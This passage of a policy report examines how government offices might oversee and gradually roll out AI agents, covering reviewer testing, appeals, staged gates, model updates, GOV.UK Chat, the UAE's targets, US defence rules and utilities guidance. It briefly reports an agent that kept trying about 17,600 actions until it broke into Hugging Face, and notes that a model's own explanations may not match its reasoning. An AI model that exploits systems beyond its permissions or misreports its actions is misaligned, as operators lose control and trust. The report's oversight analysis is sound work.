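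That conclusion is closer to Green's than it first appears, because under both, nobody should rely on a reviewer without evidence that the review works. If a test goes badly, however, someone who believes in oversight will probably look for better screens and training, while Green's approach gives the agency a reason not to use the tool. For an agent that stops payments, Green has the better case, because even with the best screen in the approval experiment, almost a quarter of the harmful requests got through. But review by institutions can't completely replace individual review, since a public hearing on an agent won't reveal that a particular claimant missed a letter because she was in hospital.

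*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes how to test reviewers. The organisation mixes wrong proposals into the normal queue and stops any that reviewers approve from taking effect. It also records how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. If approval is a formality, the agent is more independent than the policy says. If a benefits office planted 100 wrongful suspensions over a few months and its reviewers rejected 60, it could estimate their catch rate at 60%, give or take about ten percentage points.

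### The October 2026 disagreement

At a technology summit in Washington on 21 October 2026, two federal officials took opposite positions on human review. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because cutbacks had left too few staff and too little contract support (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He wanted agents to do the work and report back. Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), said that a human always had to be in the loop (MeriTalk, 2026). He compared using AI to giving a gun to a child, where the adult remains responsible.

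Rojas would still give agents minimal privileges, rather than the access rights of the employee using them, and would monitor the department's networks continuously. At the same event, Felipe Fernandez of Fortinet Federal, a security supplier, said that controls should sit outside the agent and that the staff responsible for it need a "kill switch".

The arithmetic supports Rojas on workload. If cuts reduced the 63 reviewers to 20, they would have 58 seconds for each of the 10,000 actions. The office could still say that a human was in the loop, which would nominally satisfy Phogat's principle. But Rojas's safeguards deal mainly with security. Network monitoring can show that an agent has opened a database it should not use. It is much less likely to reveal that the agent has suspended the wrong person's payment, because the agent does that with access it is supposed to have.

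Neither official is reported as saying which tasks he had in mind, and the answer probably depends on the task. A wrong label on a help desk ticket is easy to correct, while a wrong entry on a border watchlist could get someone detained. An agency that can't review every ticket can let the agent handle tickets and audit a sample. If it can't review the few hundred actions that could seriously hurt someone, it should not let the agent take them. Staff cuts make review harder without reducing the harm from an error.

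Interviews with German civil servants suggest that many public bodies aren't organised for continuous review. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, by Chris Schmitz, Jonathan Rystrøm and Jan Batzner, draws on interviews with six officials from three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency. The agencies' oversight units mostly became involved at particular events, such as a new project or a new kind of data, and seldom stayed involved after giving approval. Few of the agencies had rules specific to AI, such as logging requirements, and only one official mentioned an AI governance body with formal authority.

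That system suits software that stays the same between approvals, but an agent produces events all day. So Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner want the departments that use agents to do much of the supervision, using screens designed with non-technical staff. But those staff are already overloaded, so the plan will fail unless managers reduce their other work. Relations with the oversight units were also often adversarial, and some teams cut back their projects before showing them to the unit. The findings come from only six interviews, all with people from a course that Schmitz coordinated, so they may not hold across Germany or in other countries.

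### Notice, reasons and appeal

An appeal is the last safeguard against errors that earlier checks missed. It works only if the person affected finds out about the decision, understands it and reaches someone who can change it.

The first of these is not guaranteed. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025) warns that people may not know that an automated system has made a decision about them. A useful letter would say what changed and when, that an agent made the change, and how to object. But some errors never produce a letter. If an agent puts a claim in the wrong queue, the claimant notices only a delay.

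Giving reasons requires good records. For each case, an office should be able to retrieve:

- the documents the agent opened and the facts it took from them
- the rule it applied
- every action, with its time and result
- the version of the model and the permissions it had that day
- who approved the action, if anyone did, and what their screen showed

The software around the agent, rather than the agent itself, should record what the agent did, because a model's explanation may not match how it reached an answer, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note. Hossain and colleagues built a system that records the agent's actual tool calls and their effects, and ignores the agent's description of them.

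The model version matters because a supplier can replace a model between the decision and the appeal. Suppose an agent suspends a payment in January, the supplier changes the model in February and the claimant appeals in March. If the office reruns the case, it will test a different system from the one that made the mistake. Caputo proposes that agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" on each AI system they use in official actions, covering its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. Under this proposal, a model change that effectively changed the rule it applies would require a new legal process, and courts would defer to agencies that had properly audited their systems. The proposal would make judges' work easier, but claimants would still need the records of their own cases.

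Even with perfect records, most errors will go uncorrected if few people appeal. If all 80 errors that get past the reviewers each day hurt the claimant, one in ten of those claimants appeals, and 80% of the appeals succeed, the office corrects about six errors a day and the other 74 stand. A manager who counts successful appeals will see about six in 10,000 actions and may conclude that the agent is excellent, although the error rate after review is more than 12 times as high.

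Green similarly objects to relying on review after the fact, because it leaves the burden of challenging a decision on people who may lack the means or knowledge to do so. If an agent's errors shifted from people who complain to people who don't, appeals would fall and the agent would appear to have improved. Appeals also reveal few overpayments, since few people challenge a decision in their favour.

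An office can rely less on appeals to protect people. It can phone people who do not answer a letter before it stops their payments, and it can include decisions that nobody appealed in its audits. It can also treat every successful appeal as a sign that other people may have the same problem. If one appeal shows that the agent misreads joint tenancy agreements, the office can search the logs for other joint tenancy cases and correct the same error there. Australia's department did not go back and correct similar cases when tribunals rejected Robodebt's income averaging.

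## How are agents rolled out in stages?

Reviewers miss errors and few people appeal, so an office should also limit the harm an agent can do while its reliability is uncertain. The office can give the agent very little authority at first and add more as evidence of safe performance builds up, an approach known as graduated autonomy. Each increase depends on a gate, a condition the office sets in advance. If results get worse, the office restores an earlier version of the agent or takes away some of its authority, which is called a rollback.

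The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend deploying agents in phases, beginning with clearly defined, low-risk tasks. They advise organisations to keep evaluating the agent and to put reversibility ahead of efficiency until security standards mature. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs to exist, since abolishing it may be safer than giving it to an agent. They leave each office to define the phases and decide how much evidence should justify each one.

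### The authority ladder

Gleb Tsipursky, a consultant who helps organisations adopt AI, proposed three levels of authority in his September 2026 commentary for FedScoop:

- Advisory AI reads approved information and proposes outputs, while a person remains responsible for acting. Agencies could use it widely, with ordinary checks on privacy and accuracy.
- Bounded agents take reversible actions in a tightly limited environment. They need short-lived credentials, full logs, clear thresholds for human approval, and least privilege, meaning only the access that the present task requires.
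- Consequential agents can change important records, run code on live systems, write to outsiders without review, or make decisions with legal or financial effects. Before granting this authority, an agency would need an independent evaluation, strong isolation, continuous monitoring, a fast way to revoke credentials and a tested plan for incidents.

The change-of-address agent has features of more than one level. Correcting a postcode is reversible, but the agent then posts a letter that nobody has reviewed, and sending an unreviewed external message makes it a consequential agent. The office could keep the agent on the middle level by allowing it to send only a standard letter whose wording staff have approved.

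A staged rollout works only if agents stay within their permissions, and Tsipursky gives reasons to doubt that they always will. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In the Hugging Face break-in, an agent took about 17,600 actions over several days. Many failed, but the agent kept trying until it found a way through. An office therefore needs to limit what the agent's account can do and also separate the agent from sensitive systems on the network.

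Tsipursky would allow agents to take consequential actions if they had these safeguards. The security agencies are stricter. They advise keeping agents to low-risk tasks and having a person approve any high-impact action in advance. A benefits office that follows their advice can plan for an agent that suspends payments by itself, but should not deploy one yet.

### Five stages for a benefits agent

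The table divides the rollout of a benefits agent into five stages. The numbers are suggestions for an office where the agent handles 200 cases a day.

| Stage | Access | Evidence | Gate to the next stage | Trigger for rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Copies of real cases; no output takes effect | Comparison with staff decisions | 3,000 cases without a serious error | The agent reaches a live system |
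| Read-only use | Live records that the task needs | Accuracy of answers; which records it opened | 3,000 answers without a serious error or a privacy breach | It opens a record it does not need |
| Drafting for approval | The same records, plus a queue for draft changes | Edits, rejections, and planted errors that reviewers catch | 3,000 drafts without a serious error, on a second reading | More serious errors than staff make |
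| Reversible actions | Can change addresses, up to a daily limit; still only drafts suspensions | Weekly audits; time taken to find and undo errors | 30,000 cases in which it drafts no wrongful suspension | Three errors in a weekly audit of 100 cases |
| Consequential actions | Can suspend payments, up to a daily limit | Checks on every suspension at first, then on a large sample | None, but an official must renew the permission each year | Two wrongful suspensions in a month |

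In shadow running, the agent works on real cases, but caseworkers decide them without seeing its answers. If the agent and caseworkers disagree in 4% of 3,000 cases, experts have 120 cases to examine, which takes 20 hours at ten minutes each. Experts should also check some of the cases where staff and agent agree, because both may follow the same bad rule. Shadow running cannot show how claimants would respond to the agent's work, such as a confusing letter, because they never receive it.

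Once the agent moves to read-only use, staff see its answers and may act on them. The risk depends on what it can read. MeriTalk's *OPM Launches AI Chatbot for Federal Workforce Data* (2026) describes a low-risk example that the US government's personnel office released in October. A language model turns a question into a database query, which the user can see. The data is public, so a mistake produces a wrong statistic but cannot expose anyone's private file. A benefits agent reads private records even at this stage, so it should have no way to send messages outside the office.

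When the agent drafts changes for approval, the approval rate alone is weak evidence. A second caseworker should reread a sample without knowing the first caseworker's decision. The office should also keep testing its reviewers by planting errors in drafts, since it will still rely on them for suspensions in the next stage.

An address change is reversible only if the system keeps the old address and someone notices the mistake in time. The office could send a notice to both addresses and wait three working days before any other system uses the new one. It should also practise by making 100 false changes in a test copy of the database and timing how long staff take to find and undo them.

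Each action has its own stage, so one agent can be at several stages at once. It might update addresses on its own, draft suspensions for a caseworker, and have no access to medical files. For high-stakes actions, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend requiring both agreement among several agents and a person's approval. They say the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

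### When to roll back

A rollback trigger has to distinguish a real fault from bad luck. Suppose the agent normally makes one minor error in 200 cases and the office audits 100 cases a week. If a single error triggered a rollback, the office would withdraw the agent in about 39% of weeks even though nothing had changed. If it took three errors in a week to trigger a rollback, chance alone would cause one only about once in 70 weeks. If the error rate rose to one in 20, each weekly audit would have about an 88% chance of finding at least three errors.

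Some events, such as sending a medical file to a stranger, should trigger a rollback the first time they happen. The security agencies recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. They also recommend keeping earlier versions of the agent, so that an organisation can return to one that worked. If the cause is a new benefit rule or a broken database, an earlier version won't help, and the office has to reduce the agent's authority instead.

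Rolling back an agent stops new errors but does not correct old ones. If the office discovers a fault after three weeks, it has 3,000 cases to check. It also needs people to take over the agent's work. At ten minutes a case, 200 cases a day take more than 33 hours, which is the work of just over four full-time caseworkers.

### How model updates can stop an agent from passing a gate

An agent that handles 200 cases a day takes 15 working days to complete 3,000 cases and 150 to complete 30,000. By the rule of three, 3,000 cases without a failure put the failure rate below about one in 1,000, and 30,000 put it below about one in 10,000. If the supplier changes the model every 60 working days, and the office restarts its count each time because the new model might fail in new ways, the agent can complete only 12,000 cases before each restart. However well it performs, it never reaches the 30,000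 cases needed to pass the stricter gate.

Even without the updates, a gate that allows no failures rejects many good agents. An agent that fails once in 100,000 cases, a tenth of the allowed rate, has only a 74% chance of completing 30,000 cases without a failure. Allowing one failure in 47,000 cases gives the same assurance and raises the agent's chance of passing to 92%, but the test then takes 235 working days.

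With more cases a day, the agent would reach 30,000 sooner. At 500 a day it would get there on the 60th day, just as the model changed. At 1,000 a day it would take 30 days, leaving another 30 to use the new authority. An office cannot increase the number of people who move house, but several offices can combine their results if they run the same version with the same tools and instructions. They can also replay old cases, which are not limited to 200 a day. Old cases may not reflect recent changes in the law, and an office that reuses them to correct every version will gradually tune the agent to those cases, so it should add new ones each time.

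The office can require the supplier to keep one version of the model available for a set period. If that period is 250 working days, or about a year, and testing takes 150, the agent has 100 days left to work with the new authority. The office must not change the agent's instructions or tools during the period, because those changes can affect its behaviour too. It also misses any improvements in newer models and may still have to accept an urgent security fix.

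A new version often behaves much like the old one, so discarding every earlier result may be too strict. The office could instead give old cases less weight. If it halved their weight at each update, the total would be 12,000 at the end of the first period, 18,000 after the second and 21,000 after the third, and it would never exceed 24,000. The total can reach the 30,000 needed to pass the gate only if old cases keep more than 60% of their weight at each update. If they kept 75%, the agent would pass after about 226 working days, then fall below 30,000 again 14 days later when the model next changed.

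The office therefore needs evidence for how much weight it gives the old version's results. It can run both versions on the same 3,000 past cases and have staff examine only those where the two act differently. If they differ in 1% of cases, staff have 30 to read. If the versions closely match, the office has more reason to rely on the old evidence, though 3,000 cases may not reveal a rare new fault.

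An agent with narrower permissions, which cannot suspend payments, doesn't need to pass the stricter gate. It could pass the 3,000-case gate in 15 working days, then update addresses for the remaining 45 working days before the next model change. If it proposed a suspension in 3% of cases, caseworkers would have six proposals a day to review, which would take about an hour and a half at 16 minutes each. Narrowing permissions looks like the best option to start with, because it also limits the damage if the test results are misleading.

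### GOV.UK Chat, from prototype to release

The British government's chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, answers questions using published official guidance. It is an assistant and cannot change anyone's records. Its developer, the Government Digital Service (GDS), still took 34 months to move it from a prototype in July 2023 to an official release in May 2026.

Nearly 70% of early users found the prototype useful, but GPSJ quotes GDS as admitting that some answers were not accurate enough for GOV.UK and that a few presented false information as fact. GDS decided to keep testing, and wrote in 2024 that it was "not moving fast and breaking things", as UKAuthority reported.

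In the first large pilot of GOV.UK Chat, which began on the web in 2024, 10,136 users asked 23,838 questions. In a second pilot, in the GOV.UK app, 641 people had access for four weeks and asked another 2,670. According to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service (GDS), 2026), accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest measurement to 90%. GDS credits both its data scientists and better underlying models. An answer counted as accurate only if it met every standard for published content, so many of the remaining failures were incomplete answers.

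GDS also recorded 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into giving inappropriate or harmful answers, and the chatbot's safeguards blocked them all. By the rule of three, if future attempts resembled these, up to about one in 170 might succeed, and skilled attackers could succeed more often. The evidence on satisfaction is more limited because GDS analysed only 45 survey responses from the app pilot. It reports that 73% of surveyed users found the tool useful and 64% were satisfied, which probably represents 33 and 29 people.

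*Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), from the Government Digital Service (GDS), says the team scored each new version's answers on six criteria, including factual accuracy, completeness and consistency. The team aimed to improve at least one criterion without making any other worse. This is a sensible rule for a benefits agent too, because a faster version that wrongly stopped more payments would fail it. GDS combined automated tests with expert review and live monitoring, but its accounts do not give a minimum score the chatbot had to reach before release.

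On 26 March 2026, GDS made the chatbot available in the app without publicity, to watch how the safeguards worked in normal use. By the time it announced the release on 14 May, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, and performance matched that of the recent pilot, according to Hargrove (2026), in *Answers in seconds, 24/7*. At 90% accuracy, roughly 1,500 of the answers would have been inaccurate. That risk is easier to accept because users can check the linked guidance and the government has kept its helplines open. The app had about 563,000 registered users, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, so the quiet launch reached less than 2% of the tool's potential users.

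While developing GOV.UK Chat, GDS switched from the technology behind ChatGPT to Anthropic's Claude models, and it built the system to accept new models as they appear. This flexibility was useful because better models helped raise the system's accuracy. A benefits agent that can suspend payments would need much more retesting after a change of model, because claimants can't ignore a stopped payment the way they can ignore a bad answer.

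### The planned jobseeker agent

GDS is also experimenting with an agent for people looking for work. In August 2025 the government announced that the agent might later complete forms, book appointments and update people's addresses with several public bodies. Use would be optional, and the government promised an evaluation before each new stage. The UK government's *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home* says national rollout could begin in late 2027 if all goes well.

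The first version does much less. Anthropic, which the government chose as its partner in January 2026, describes it as an assistant that gives career advice, helps people find training and directs them to services. It also remembers earlier conversations, though users can control what it keeps. Most of these functions are at the advisory level of Tsipursky's ladder, but the memory creates a privacy risk that GOV.UK Chat avoids by filtering out personal information.

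On 16 March 2026 the minister, Ian Murray, told parliament that the pilot would be "concluding soon" and that an evaluation would follow, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). The government does not seem to have published the results by early December. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether the late-2027 date is realistic, particularly for an agent that changes records at several public bodies. The pilot covers career advice, so it provides little evidence about how safely the agent would change someone's address.

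In January 2027, government engineers will begin a separate project in Liverpool to build tools that help advisers support young people into work. The Cabinet Office's *Government's top AI engineers to help Liverpool's young people into work* (2026) promises data-sharing agreements and privacy assessments before the team uses any personal information. Trained staff, not the AI, will always decide what support a young person receives.

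### The United Arab Emirates' two-year target

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) started with a deadline, announcing in April 2026 that it would move 50% of its government's sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making". Its leaders said they would assess ministers and agency heads partly on how quickly they adopted the technology, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. In the same announcement, the government promised a phased rollout that would depend on continuous assessment of performance and impact.

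Some parts of the government have set higher targets. The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs plans to convert 75% of its work in four stages: assessing readiness, building skills, piloting and launching specialised agents, and full rollout, according to Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*. This resembles a staged rollout, but the article gives no error rate or other result that an agent must achieve to move to the next stage.

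The first federal agents, launched in May, were less ambitious than the target suggests. Those for procurement and customer service mainly help staff work faster, and the tax agent helps check data and review returns, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat*. Local governments have gone further. Ajman has used an agent to renew a trade licence, and a feature of Abu Dhabi's TAMM platform automatically renews certain licences and medical appointments.

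Dubai's electricity and water utility converted 16 of its 21 services to what it calls autonomous ones in less than 90 days, according to *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026), from the state news agency WAM. Thirteen of the 16 depend on the same payment reconciliation framework, so the utility may have automated far fewer than 16 separate processes. A shared framework can justify fast expansion because one thorough test covers much of the risk in all 13 services, but one fault could also affect all of them.

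The UAE has added safeguards since setting the deadline. In August a national committee told agencies in a design guide to get a customer's consent before an agent acts. On 22 October the government opened a laboratory where agencies can test and approve agents before launch. The first federal agents had been running for months by then.

On 25 November the Cabinet approved a strategy that describes the target more cautiously, as a move to "models supported by Agentic AI" across 50% of operations, services and procedures, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). This wording might cover an assistant that drafts a decision for an official, so the government could meet its target without giving agents much independent authority. The same article reports a plan to open Mira, a single agent for government services, to all users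 from March 2027. The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) reports that Mira will first handle matters such as work permits and passports.

Official accounts of the programme report numbers of services, trained employees and users, but no error rates for the agents, so it is too early to say whether the UAE is moving too fast. It is probably safe to quickly automate licence renewals for people who have paid and consented, but not work permit refusals, and a percentage target counts both equally. An official whose performance rating depends on speed also has a reason to choose an easy test for moving to the next stage.

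### How security approval and purchasing set the pace

An agent that passes every test may still have to wait for permission to connect to live systems. In US federal agencies, for example, a senior official must authorise a system's security before it goes into use. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list what an organisation should have in place before it introduces an agent, including strong authentication, credentials that expire when a job ends, checks on outside components and a rehearsed response to incidents. An office that already has these measures for its other software can start quickly, but one that still shares passwords between systems has months of work to do first, much of which it would need to do even without an agent.

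The timing of security reviews can matter more than the number of test cases. Suppose a review of each new model takes 40 working days. If the review starts after the 15-day test, the agent can use its new authority for only five of the 60 days before the next update. If the review and the test start together, the agent can use it for 20 days. The office could save more time by agreeing in advance which changes need a full review. A new model with the same permissions might need only a repeat of the tests and a short check, while access to another database would need the full review.

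The office can keep an agent stable enough to test only if the purchase contract allows it. The contract should require notice before a model changes, a minimum period of availability for each version, access to the logs, and a way to return to an earlier version. If the supplier can replace the model without notice, staff may not know that their evidence is out of date.

Tsipursky suggests that every agent come with an "authority statement" listing its credentials, the networks and data it can reach, whether it can run code or contact outsiders, and what it can do without approval. Purchasing officials and the agency's chief information officer would have to approve any increase in these powers. This would help prevent an administrator from turning an assistant into an agent by changing a setting. The statement would also let buyers compare products that have the same sales description but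 different powers.

Paying nothing for a pilot makes it easier to start and, in principle, to stop, but it can cause difficulties later. The tender notice for the jobseeker agent, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025), gives an estimated value of zero pounds for a year's work, with a possible six-month extension. The government asked AI companies to contribute specialists and said it would keep ownership of the product. If the service came to depend on one company's model, the government would be in a weak position to negotiate a price. Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to maintain the system independently, which would reduce that risk if achieved.

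### How a pilot becomes permanent

A pilot can become a permanent service without anyone deciding that it should. Managers add a few more users, staff stop practising the old procedure, and the office renews the contract because the agent now does necessary work. A pilot that began with 1% of an office's cases and grew by a quarter each month would handle about 15% after a year, without any single increase large enough to look like a launch. M-25-21 sets no numerical limit on the size or length of an exempt pilot, so an agency could continue one for a long time before anyone questioned the exemption.

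The label "experimental" is a poor guide to whether an agent has passed its gates. In August 2026, three months after the chatbot's official release, Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still called it "experimental". GDS had tested the chatbot extensively, but an office could use the same word for an agent that had never passed a gate.

An expiry date is a more reliable safeguard. When the pilot starts, the office can set the agent's credentials to expire on a certain day unless a named official extends them after seeing the results. If the evaluation is late, the agent loses access, so people who want to keep the agent have a strong reason to finish the evaluation. The office should also cap the number of cases and keep enough caseworkers to take over.

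Some pilots should end at that point, and their results can still help other teams. The National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers* found that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions tests and refines ideas before extending them, but needs to share its lessons more consistently, including those from ideas it dropped. The auditors also recommended giving staff clearer guidance on how much risk they may take. The office running an agent pilot could put that guidance on one page listing the next gate, the rollback triggers and the date access ends.

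## How do defence, utilities and medical regulators set the pace?

Armed forces, utilities and makers of medical devices run systems whose failure can kill people or stop an essential operation, but they set the pace of change in different ways. In the United States, defence leaders have ordered their staff to adopt AI as quickly as possible, although senior officials must still approve some autonomous weapons twice. Security agencies advise power and water companies to keep language models away from safety decisions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers get future changes to medical devices approved in advance, which is probably the most useful example for a benefits office.

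### Defence: an order to move fast

On 9 January, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy. In it, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely an AI system does what people intend.

Hegseth backed this up by requiring the department's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) to arrange for the newest commercial models to reach staff within 30 days of public release. Buyers must treat this as a primary criterion when choosing a model. The CDAO also ranks projects by speed and impact and reports on them every month. A unit that refuses it data has seven days to justify the refusal. Under least privilege, the person asking for access has to justify the request, but here whoever wants to restrict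 access has to justify the restriction.

The strategy lists security authorisations and testing among the possible "blockers", and a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that is not in statute. Hegseth promised a "wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress" in a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

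The 30-day rule leaves little time for testing. In about 21 working days, an office with 200 cases a day could try a new model on about 4,200 live cases. That is enough to show that the model's failure rate is below roughly one in 1,400, but showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take more than 1,400 cases a day. Simulation can supply cases faster, and one of the strategy's seven lead projects aims to speed it up. But a benefits office would want its supplier to keep one version available for a year, which is almost the opposite of what Hegseth wants.

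The same judgement about risk covers very different work. One lead project builds agents for office tasks, while another develops them for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the steps from finding a target to striking it). Moving fast may well be right for an agent that formats reports, but that is little reason to move fast with one that helps choose targets.

### GenAI.mil

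Most of the agents that defence staff have built so far seem to be for office work. GenAI.mil, the Department of War's AI platform, opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. In March 2026 Google added Agent Designer, which lets staff build agents by describing them in ordinary language. *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026) says the tool is for unclassified work. The department's *Launch of Agent Designer* says all three million personnel can use it and share their agents with colleagues "for immediate deployment". Its examples include writing reports after an operation and turning sensitive images into memos. This is an assistant's work as long as a person takes any action that follows.

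Pentagon staff had created 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil by late April, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). By June, 1.6 million people had used the platform and deployed hundreds of thousands of agents (CDAO, 2026). These counts measure use, and staff may have built many of the agents once and abandoned them. An Air Force Personnel Center notice dated 1 September lists ChatGPT and Grok as additions.

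Nobody could review every agent before people used it. At half an hour each, checking the first 100,000 would take 50,000 hours, or more than 25 years of one person's work. Safety depends on which systems the platform lets agents use and what they can do there. A bad agent that can only read documents and draft text wastes time or misleads its user. But if the department later connects the platform to payroll or supply systems, thousands of existing agents could gain the power to change records without anyone having reviewed them for that.

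### Two reviews for autonomous weapons

The rules for weapons are much stricter. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

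At the first review, the officials check that the design lets commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They also check that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, will stop or ask an operator. They require a test plan and a preliminary legal review. By the second review, testers must have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

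The directive requires "sufficient confidence" and a standard of testing that matches the consequences of hitting the wrong target, but it sets no maximum failure rate. The under secretary for research oversees the setting of minimum thresholds. The directive also notes that a weapon that never fires would be perfectly safe but useless, so the aim is to reduce failures to an acceptable level while still completing the mission.

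After a software change, testers must confirm that critical safety features still work as well as before. The weapon must go through both senior reviews again if its algorithms, mission, targets, environment or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. This rule sets out in advance which changes need a new decision, so an office could copy it for its agents.

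Many systems do not need the senior reviews. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some defensive weapons that fire at objects, such as incoming missiles, under an operator's supervision. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities or unarmed vehicles. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need, which Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised as a loophole.

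The directive also does not require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed this out before the 2023 revision, and Scharre (2023) noted that the revision did not change the central phrase about human judgment.

There is little public evidence on how well the reviews work. In 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed one, and Breaking Defense (2023) reported that it was still unclear whether any had. If few weapons have been reviewed, the reviews can't have delayed many programmes or caught many faults.

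The directive also leaves a gap for AI agents. An agent that studies intelligence and proposes targets is probably not a weapon system. If an officer picks from its list and a missile strikes only the chosen target, the missile is semi-autonomous. Neither the agent nor the missile would need senior review, even if the officer approved a proposal every 30 seconds. A hurried approval here can kill someone, but the problem is otherwise the same as with a caseworker who clicks through an agent's suspensions.

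Hegseth's public strategy does not mention Directive 3000.09. The directive is department policy, not a statute, so the Barrier Removal Board might be able to waive its requirements, although under the directive only the deputy secretary can waive its senior reviews. Hegseth also told the CDAO to align existing AI policy guidance with the strategy.

### Delay against haste in combat

The argument for speed is stronger in war than in most government work because the enemy adapts. If opponents alter their jamming every month, a year-long test shows how a drone would have performed against jamming they no longer use. Soldiers also die while a better defence waits for approval. Hegseth wants the department to gather feedback from operators within days and push updates "faster than the enemy can adapt".

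But an enemy also looks for weaknesses, and the directive lists jamming, decoys and false signals among the causes of failure. Suppose a tested system stops 90% of incoming drones. An untested update would stop 95%, but there is a one-in-20 chance that it has a flaw that lets a new kind of decoy defeat it completely. On average the update would stop about 90%, no better than the old version. If the flaw exists, every updated unit will fail on the same day, probably one the enemy has chosen. If a few weeks of testing against decoys cut the chance of such a flaw to one in 100, the average would rise to 94%.

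Whether those weeks of testing are worthwhile depends on how many drones arrive in the meantime and how good the tests are. During heavy attacks, a commander might reasonably install the update immediately in a few units and keep the old version in the rest, so that one flaw could not disable them all. In peacetime there is much less reason to skip the tests.

Some measures can make deployment both faster and safer. Hegseth wants systems built from replaceable parts so that the department can install new models quickly, and this would also help it remove a faulty one. Clear requirements can save time too. Breaking Defense quoted one observer who thought the 2023 revision would give project managers a "green light" because they would know which criteria they had to satisfy.

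### Who decides what a model is for?

The strategy also limits the conditions that suppliers can impose. Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services and told the department to use models free from supplier policies that might limit lawful military uses.

Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two to one, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority accepted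 the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

The democratic argument for the government's position is that elected leaders and the law should decide how armed forces act. Commanders also cannot plan an operation if the supplier might object halfway through. But a developer may know better than its customer where a model is unreliable, and the law may permit a use long before it is safe. If suppliers can set no limits, the remaining safeguards are the law and the department's own rules, some of which the department can waive. A civilian agency faces the same question on a smaller scale. It should put any limit that matters into law or into the agent's permissions, because a supplier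 can change its terms of use and a later contract may override them.

### Power and water

The main security advice for power and water companies does not require them to get official approval before installing an AI system. That advice, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), is voluntary, and existing safety regulations still apply. CISA, the US cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, wrote it with eight other agencies from the United States and six allied countries. Operational technology means the systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as waterworks pumps or substation switches.

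CISA and its partners advise companies to first ask whether an established technology would do the job. They say AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. Such models can invent plausible readings, and they can give different answers to the same input because their developers usually build in some randomness. An AI system may also respond too slowly for equipment with strict timing requirements. Models have improved since December 2025, but a more capable model is not necessarily more consistent or faster.

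The guidance accepts some uses of AI. Plants already use simpler predictive models close to the equipment, for example to spot early signs of a fault. They usually use language models and agents in the business offices, and the agencies prefer that plants send data out to these systems without giving them a permanent connection back in. An agent can then help plan next month's repairs without being able to open a valve.

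Operators should test a system on dedicated test infrastructure before it reaches live equipment, starting with simple simulations and moving to realistic setups that include real hardware. They should also know how many false alarms it raises for each real fault it finds. Suppose a company has 200 generators, two of which will fail within a month. A model that detects 90% of coming failures and wrongly flags 5% of healthy machines will raise about ten false alarms and find about two real faults. Even with that detection rate, more than four in five of its alarms are wrong, and tired operators may start to ignore them.

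### Why a control system can't simply be rolled back

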